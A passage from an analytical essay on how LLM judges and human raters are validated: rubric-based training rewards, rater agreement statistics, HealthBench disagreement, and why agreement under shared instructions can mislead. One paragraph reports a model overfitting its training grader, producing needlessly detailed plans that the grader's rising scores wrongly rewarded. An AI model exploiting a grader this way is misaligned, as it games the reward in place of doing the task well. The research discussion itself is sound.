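The criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose instructions went on to define all three words at length. But the instructions also support Coyne's point, because for borderline cases OpenAI told contractors to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Contractors therefore judged the hardest cases by their own preferences, although the project was meant to reproduce the researchers' preferences. All 19 contractors who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do,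 yet raters still disagreed about a quarter of the time.

Coyne proposes separating the qualities being judged and collecting feedback on each differently. Developers might set the model's tone themselves, ask experts about medical doses, and let a representative panel decide how it should handle political controversies. They would still have to decide how much each quality counts when the qualities conflict. A validation study using this approach would give raters the judge's instructions for some qualities and withhold them for others.

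### Rubrics for people and automated graders

Developers increasingly use models instead of people to provide training feedback, as in Constitutional AI. They can put their guidelines or rubrics into the grader's prompt, then give people the same criteria to check the results. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did this for a model that writes research plans.

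Language models extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten rubric items for each goal. For example, one item required a plan for improving the documentation of software tools to work without manual intervention. A copy of the original model graded the plans the model produced in training. For each item, it listed which of seven general guidelines the plan violated, such as giving specific details or avoiding unnecessary cost. An item counted as satisfied only if this list was empty. The reward was the share of satisfied items, minus a penalty if the plan was too long or in the wrong format.

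After training, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts for each goal. They also marked whether each plan satisfied each rubric item. They had instructions to be strict and to fail an item if the plan had any relevant weakness. The instructions also listed seven conditions matching the grader's guidelines.

The experts were lenient anyway, often passing an item even if the plan addressed it imperfectly. They passed 79.8% of items for the trained model's plans and 73.8% for the original model's. Three LLM judges from other companies graded the same plans, and the next table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the experts' majority verdict. Each range spans the results for the two sets of plans.

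| Judge | On items the experts passed | On items the experts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31–34% | 96–98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–49% | 89–91% |
| GPT-5 | 22–29% | 95–98% |

The judges failed most of the items that the experts had passed, but rarely passed an item that the experts had failed. Kappa between a judge and the experts was only 0.10 to 0.25. Goel and colleagues suggest that people and models treated partly satisfied criteria differently.

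The procedure may also have made the judges stricter. They had to list a plan's weaknesses before grading anything, a step the researchers added because smaller models were too generous. The judges also saw a reference solution, which the experts' guidelines don't mention. And they had to name the violated guidelines for each item, while the experts only had to answer yes or no.

That last difference resembles the one in Balagopalan and colleagues' study, in which people found fewer violations when they judged directly whether a rule was broken than when they answered questions about its parts. If a plan has a 90% chance of meeting each of seven conditions, independently of the others, it has only a 48% chance of meeting all seven. A judge that checks each condition will fail the plan more often than not, while an expert who has a good overall impression of it may pass it.

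The study has no independent answers to show whether the experts or the judges were right. The judges followed the instruction to fail an item for any weakness more closely, but a model that has just been told to list weaknesses may find some that don't matter. Rewriting the experts' form to match the judges' procedure would show how much of the gap came from the difference in procedure.

Strictness matters less when graders only have to choose the better plan. The experts and all three judges gave the trained model's plans higher rubric scores on average, even though the judges' scores were far lower than the experts'. When the judges chose between plans using the guidelines written for the experts, their majority choice matched the experts' majority choice 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30.

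The experts may not have agreed much with each other on these choices. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of individual comparisons. If three experts had each chosen independently at that rate, all three would have preferred the trained model's plan for about 34 of the 100 goals and the original model's for about 3. The actual numbers were 31 and 2. Tied scores make this comparison rough, but it suggests that their disagreement limited how well any judge could have matched them.

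A uniformly harsh grader can still be useful in training. Goel and colleagues used a method that compares each plan's reward with those of other plans for the same goal, so subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change the comparison. But a grader that misjudges which plan is better does affect what the model learns.

### Changing the guidelines

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how different instructions affect raters' choices and the trained model's behaviour. In 2026, Coyne was still calling for experiments on how instructions affect raters. The Anthropic and research-plan projects partly answer these questions.

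Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly to recognise helpful replies did much worse than chance at recognising harmless ones, and vice versa. If a user wants help with a bank robbery, the most helpful reply is also the most harmful. The question raters are asked can therefore reverse which reply a reward model favours. The two groups of crowdworkers also had different kinds of conversation, so the question alone did not cause the effect. Training on both kinds of data largely solved the problem.

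Goel and colleagues changed the grader's instructions more directly. They trained a smaller model with different versions of the grading text, then had Claude 4 Sonnet grade the resulting plans using the full version.

| Instructions used by the grader in training | Rubric items satisfied afterwards |
|---|---|
| No training | 12.0% |
| General guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Rubric items for each goal only | 19.8% |
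| Both | 29.7% |

The test favoured the model trained with both general guidelines and rubric items, since Claude used both to grade it. But LLM judges that compared plans using the human experts' guidelines also preferred this model's plans overall, choosing them 63% of the time over those from training with general guidelines only and 69% of the time over those from training with rubric items only. On feasibility, however, they chose its plans only 16% and 29% of the time. Training with the fuller instructions seems to have made the model's plans more thorough but harder to carry out.

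Training can also fit a model too closely to how one grader applies a rubric. In the main training run, the scores from the model's own grader kept rising, but after about 120 steps the scores Claude gave no longer kept pace. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which the weaker training grader may have wrongly rewarded. Claude had the same rubric, so the rising scores partly reflected how the training grader applied it.

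In none of these comparisons did people judge the same answers under different guidelines. A direct experiment would randomly assign raters to one of two sets of guidelines, train a reward model on each group's choices, and measure how well each model agrees with new raters using each set. If each model agreed best with new raters who used the same guidelines as its training raters, it would have learned something specific to those guidelines. If both models agreed equally well with both groups of new raters, the raters probably relied mostly on standards they already had.

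## Whether agreement under shared instructions is evidence of correctness

Researchers who validate an LLM judge often give people its prompt, rubric or codebook, then check whether the people agree with the model about as often as they agree with one another. If they do, the model seems able to replace a human rater. But both rates of agreement can be high when the labels are wrong, because the people and the model may be following the same bad instruction.

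### Validation studies that use the judge's text

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to label how 14 models responded when a user disputed their answers. An expert labelled 320 of the responses using the judge's codebook. A second expert, who saw neither the judge's labels nor the first expert's, labelled 100 of these. One label, the claim outcome, records whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim.

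The table compares agreement on that label with results from Dobrowolska and colleagues, who studied biological pathways, and from *EUDAIMONIA*, which covers harmful patterns in chatbot replies. The pathway figures are alphas and the others are kappas.

| Judgment | Text shared with the model | Among people | Between people and the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a planted error remains in a pathway | Whole prompt | 0.90 | 0.90 and 1.00 |
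| Whether the right molecules enter a reaction | Whole prompt | 0.93 | 0.41 and 0.49 |
| Whether a chatbot broke a rule, first study | Rubric | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whether a chatbot broke a rule, second study | Rubric | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Outcome of a disputed claim | Codebook | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Except on the molecules, the model agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. But similar kappas can result from disagreements about different items. Alnasser and colleagues interpret their kappas of 0.54 and 0.52 as a sign that the four outcomes are hard for anyone to distinguish. Yet the two experts agreed on 69 of their 100 shared responses, and the judge gave the same label on only 44.9% of those, or about 31. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the judge matched the experts' shared verdict 85.2% of the time. So the judge often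 disagreed with the experts about how far a claim had changed, even when the experts agreed with each other.

The second study in *EUDAIMONIA* found a similar split over flattery. The study used 20 responses for each of nine rules, and two people labelled each response. On the flattery rule, the two labels matched 90% of the time. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people on 70% of comparisons, and two other judges with the same rubric, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with them on 65%. On a much larger set of responses, the three judges agreed well with one another about flattery, with kappas of 0.68 to 0.82. People and models seem to have interpreted the same words differently, each group fairly consistently, although 20 responses are too few to be sure.

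Models can also disagree with one another. Another rule forbids engagement hooks, tactics for prolonging a conversation beyond what the user wanted. GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of responses and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49.3%. Claude was much closer to the human labels. The team had revised the rubrics until Claude's verdicts matched its own reading, and it acknowledges that other judges may read the wording differently. So a good result for one judge doesn't transfer to another judge with the same rubric.

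The two biologists who worked from GPT-4o's prompt also had interpretations in common that the model did not share. They were more lenient than the model about families of molecules but stricter about temporary complexes of several molecules. They wanted the account to name the whole complex, while GPT-4o accepted a mention of its parts. The biologists probably drew on similar training to fill gaps in the prompt.

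HealthBench gave physicians and a model the same written criteria on a much larger scale. Its creators reported that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time and that the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They passed 77% of answers, and two physicians passing answers at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so kappa is just under 0.4. A model can match this level of agreement and still differ from any particular physician on many answers.

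Most of the disagreement remained when physicians shared the same criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas found that how lenient a physician was overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion being applied explained 15.8% of that variation, but at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most disagreement depended on the particular case, so rewriting a few bad criteria would probably not remove much of it.

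When human raters and a model share the same instructions, a study can establish whether people apply them consistently and whether the model applies them as people do, but not how people would have labelled the same items under different instructions. If two people and Claude all call a reply flattering, the reply may be plainly flattering, or the rubric may count ordinary courtesy as flattery.

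Readers could look for such problems if researchers published their instructions, but most don't. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 computational linguistics papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers had released the guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks and reported how they trained annotators for 18.7%. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used them to build datasets, although evaluations are where researchers use human agreement to show that a judge is reliable. These figures are based on labels from a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and whether guidelines were available was one of the questions on which human annotators agreed less. The sample also favours papers that emphasise their annotation, so the true rates may be lower.

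### Shared instructions as a common cause

Agreement between two people is good evidence that they are right when they could easily have made different mistakes. The French philosopher Condorcet formalized this idea in 1785 in what is now called his jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question, each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent. As the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

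The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why the assumption that jurors vote independently usually fails. Jurors who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake if they all heard the same dishonest witness, who is a common cause of their votes. Shared concepts and methods can also be common causes, and a rubric supplies both. Keeping raters apart, as Dobrowolska and colleagues did, stops them from copying each other but doesn't remove the influence of the prompt they all read.

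Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on factors such as what evidence people share. Raters with the same rubric may be independent in the sense that, once we know which answer the rubric favours, knowing one rater's label doesn't help us predict another's, but they are not independent in the sense that Condorcet's theorem requires.

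An invented example shows how much this matters. Every item has two possible answers, one of them right. A rubric points to the right answer on 80% of items and the wrong one on 20%. Each rater, whether a person or a model, follows the rubric 90% of the time. The rest of the time, the rater ignores it and judges with 70% accuracy. The raters decide independently whether to follow the rubric, and their judgments without it are also independent.

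1. When the rubric is right, a rater is right with probability 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.97.
2. When the rubric is wrong, a rater is right only by ignoring it and then judging correctly, with probability 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07.
3. Over all items, each rater is right with probability 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.07 = 0.79.
4. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong. The probability is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418 when the rubric is right and 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.8698 when it is wrong. Overall, they agree with probability 0.80 × 0.9418 + 0.20 × 0.8698 = 0.927.
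5. Both are right with probability 0.80 × 0.97² + 0.20 × 0.07² = 0.754. An answer on which they agree is therefore right with probability 0.754 / 0.927 = 0.813.

Two raters who are also right 79% of the time but make fully independent errors would agree on only 0.79² + 0.21² = 66.8% of items. Both would be right on 62.4% of items, so an agreed answer would be right 62.4 / 66.8 = 93.4% of the time.

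The raters who share a rubric agree much more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. A single rater's answer has a 79% chance of being right. Learning that the other rater agrees raises that chance to 81.3% for the pair who share a rubric and to 93.4% for the independent pair. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve the problem. If the two answers are equally common, kappa is still higher for the raters who share a rubric (0.85) than for the independent raters (0.34).

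Agreement is also very weak evidence of how good the rubric is. The next table varies only how often the rubric points to the right answer.

| Items on which the rubric is right | Accuracy of each rater | Agreement | Accuracy of agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.5% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| 80% | 79.0% | 92.7% | 81.3% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 91.3% | 62.0% |

Each rater's accuracy is more than 30 percentage points lower with the worst rubric than with the best, but agreement is only 2.5 points lower. A researcher who saw only the agreement figures would have no reason to prefer one rubric to another.

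Adding raters doesn't solve the problem either. When raters share the rubric that is right on 80% of items, the majority verdict of three is right 80.1% of the time, and larger panels stay at about 80%. Three independent raters with the same individual accuracy would reach 88.6%, and larger independent panels would do better.

The encyclopedia entry describes a related dilemma for jury theorems. To make votes independent, we have to hold their common causes fixed. But some of those causes are misleading, and when they are, voters are no longer more likely to be right than wrong. In the example, raters are independent once we know whether the rubric is right on an item, but when the rubric is wrong, each rater has only a 7% chance of being right.

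The rubric still improves each rater's accuracy, from the 70% they would achieve without it to 79%. But it makes the labels that two raters agree on slightly less accurate. Without the rubric, two raters working independently would agree on 58% of items and be right on 84.5% of those, compared with 81.3% for raters with the rubric.

The example may overstate the problem if people notice and reject bad instructions more often than it assumes. But they don't always reject them. RubricBench's annotators used poor rubrics that a model had written. Raters can also share mistakes for reasons unrelated to the rubric, which makes their agreement even weaker evidence of correctness.

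A second LLM judge's agreement is weak evidence that the first one's verdict is correct, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch gave identical criteria to three LLM judges and to Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with rating scales. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Rating conventions missing from the criteria may be part of the reason. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be defensible, since the human raters disagreed on most of the items that several people had rated.

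### Applying a rubric and measuring a quality

Social scientists face the same problem when they code texts. Nakamura and colleagues draw on Klaus Krippendorff, an authority on content analysis, who holds that its inferences should be both replicable and valid. They also draw on the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, who describe how a researcher moves from a concept to a measurement. The researcher starts with a background concept, the full range of meanings people attach to a word such as "democracy", then chooses one specific formulation, the systematized concept, and devises a procedure for measuring it, such as a codebook.

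High agreement under a shared codebook is evidence only of reliability. The codebook is valid if its labels track the systematized concept, which is the specific definition the researcher has adopted. Agreement doesn't test whether the labels do this, or whether the researcher chose a sensible definition.

The chatbot rules in *EUDAIMONIA* illustrate each step. The researchers began with the concern that chatbots harm people by encouraging them to become attached or dependent. With advice from psychologists and others, they turned this concern into rules, such as one against unsolicited praise, and wrote a rubric for each. A human–human kappa of 0.76 means that people can apply the rubrics fairly consistently, but it does not show that breaking the rules harms users. The researchers say that they measure behaviours they regard as precursors of harm, and that measuring the harm itself would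 require observing users over time.

Separate physicians had classified some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Borgohain and Mariathas found that, compared with conversations without uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the user had left out context or phrased the question ambiguously, but almost the same when medicine itself had no clear answer. Physicians can agree that a reply met a criterion, such as admitting uncertainty, without knowing which treatment would work. High agreement about criteria is therefore no sign that the medical question has a known answer.

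A rule for doubtful cases, such as answering "no" when uncertain, can raise agreement, but Nakamura and colleagues warn that it may make the labels less valid.

An omission can have the same effect. Suppose a medical rubric checks whether an answer recommends the right drug but has no criterion for the dose. Raters who follow the rubric strictly will all pass an answer that recommends the right drug at a fatal dose. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a way to look for such gaps. A language model inserts errors into medical answers, and a grader scores the original and altered versions against the same HealthBench rubrics. If the grader's verdicts on the criteria don't change, either the rubric has no criterion that covers the error or the grader has missed it. Agreement between graders wouldn't reveal a gap in the rubric, because graders who follow the rubric would all overlook the error.

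### When agreement is the right thing to measure

Researchers have good reasons for giving people the model's instructions, and for some purposes the resulting agreement is exactly what they need.

Agreement is excellent evidence of correctness when the rubric defines the right answer, as it does when developers want raters to apply company policy. In the invented example, the rubric would then be right on every item. Each rater would be right 97% of the time, the two would agree on 94.2% of items, and their agreed answers would be right 99.9% of the time.

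This argument covers audits of whether a model follows a policy, training that uses a model to apply the developers' criteria, and attempts to reproduce a benchmark's published scoring. Even then, a policy settles only the cases its wording covers. If the wording is vague, the standard is what its author meant, and two raters can agree on a reading the author didn't intend. The argument also doesn't show whether the policy is wise. A high score on the rubric can't justify a claim that a chatbot is safe, or that one essay is better than another, without other evidence that the rubric measures safety or quality.

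Giving people and a model the same instructions also makes the comparison fairer. If their instructions differ, a disagreement may come from the instructions rather than from how well they judge. Nakamura and colleagues therefore stopped their coders from discussing difficult cases, because discussion could have given the coders rules that the models didn't have. They acknowledge that their coders probably agreed less as a result than a trained team would have.

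Giving the model and human coders the same instructions is the right choice for deciding whether the model can replace a coder who would otherwise use the same codebook. A researcher who trusts the codebook, and finds that the model agrees with coders as well as they agree with one another, has good reason to use the model. But this comparison tests the raters and not the codebook, so the model and the coders can agree closely even when the codebook is bad.

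Nakamura and colleagues found that the same texts divided both people and models, which supports their view that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence. But if human labels can be wrong, a model isn't necessarily right when it matches them. The researchers themselves treat agreement between people and models as one piece of the accumulated evidence needed to establish validity.

Their argument supports using disagreement to find unclear texts and rules. It gives less reason to trust the labels everyone agrees on, because a clear rule produces agreement even when the rule is bad. For example, if a codebook for political texts classified every mention of "security" as military, raters would agree with each other but mislabel every speech about social security.

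### Designing a stronger test

The most direct improvement is to add a second group of human raters who follow independently written instructions, as in the four-way experiment described at the start. Someone who knows the subject but has never seen the judge's prompt would write these instructions in similar detail, working from a description of what the ratings are for.

Suppose that this second text also points to the right answer on 80% of items in the invented example, but that its errors are unrelated to the original's. A person who uses it and a model that uses the original will behave like the fully independent pair. They will agree on 66.8% of items instead of 92.7%, and their agreed answers will be right 93.4% of the time. The lower agreement would look worse in a paper but would be much stronger evidence that the agreed labels are right. In practice, two authors will make some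 of the same mistakes, so agreement would fall by less and would be weaker evidence than in this example.

If raters given the independent text agree with the model nearly as often as raters given the judge's text do, the original result didn't depend on the shared wording. If they agree with the model much less, the researchers should check how well they agree with one another. Low agreement may mean that the independent text is vague. High agreement probably means that the two texts define the quality differently, and someone has to decide which definition is better.

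Recruiting more people to use the same rubric doesn't show how much the result depends on that rubric. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical models, two separate groups of physicians each judged the same 82,500 cases of whether an answer met a rubric item. The judge's macro F1, which averages its F1 on "met" and "not met" decisions, was 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other. The gap gives an idea of how much the result depends on the choice of physicians.

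A cheaper but weaker option is to ask each rater for two labels, the one the rubric implies and the one they would give without it. Items where the two labels differ would be good ones to review when revising the rubric. The rubric would still influence the second label, though.

Raters in every group should also not see the model's output, including any examples in the instructions that the model scored. In the New York study, showing raters GPT-4's labels inflated its measured F1. Researchers who tune a rubric on a judge's verdicts should say so and test the rubric on new items, because the tuning may build in an interpretation that experts don't share, as may have happened in Han and Kim's study.

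Blind raters can still share a mistake, so the researchers also need a standard from outside the rubric. For factual questions, this could be a reference work or a later outcome, such as whether a patient recovered. Planted errors are useful because the researchers know what they changed. For a quality such as good writing, the expert panel suggested earlier would supply evidence, but its judgments could be wrong.

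The researchers should compare this standard with a random sample of all the items, including those on which the raters agree. Sending experts only the disagreements would save their time but miss the errors that the raters share. In the example with the shared rubric, two raters would disagree on about 73 of 1,000 items and agree on the other 927, and about 174 of those 927 labels would be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with a random sample and directing most human review to texts on which models disagree. The random sample would catch shared errors only if the reviewers were willing to question the codebook.

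Checking the agreed labels need not take much work. In a sample of 100, an expert would find about 81 correct if the raters shared the rubric and about 93 if their errors were independent. That sample would usually be enough to tell the two situations apart, provided the expert was reliable.

Finally, researchers should report agreement separately for items on which the rubric is contested. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of clear items and 55% of contested ones, an average of 85% describes neither group and would change with the mix of items. Ideally, other people would identify the contested items before anyone compares labels, as HealthBench's physicians did when they classified its conversations. If researchers instead select the items on which raters disagreed, low agreement on those items is guaranteed.

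Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range for contested items that have no single right answer. Suppose that 25 of 100 speeches clearly describe climate change as a security threat, 55 clearly don't, and 20 could reasonably go either way. Treating all the doubtful speeches as "no" gives 25%, and treating them all as "yes" gives 45%, so the researchers would report a range of 25% to 45%. If the shared codebook had told everyone to answer "no" when in doubt, people and the model could have agreed perfectly on 25%.
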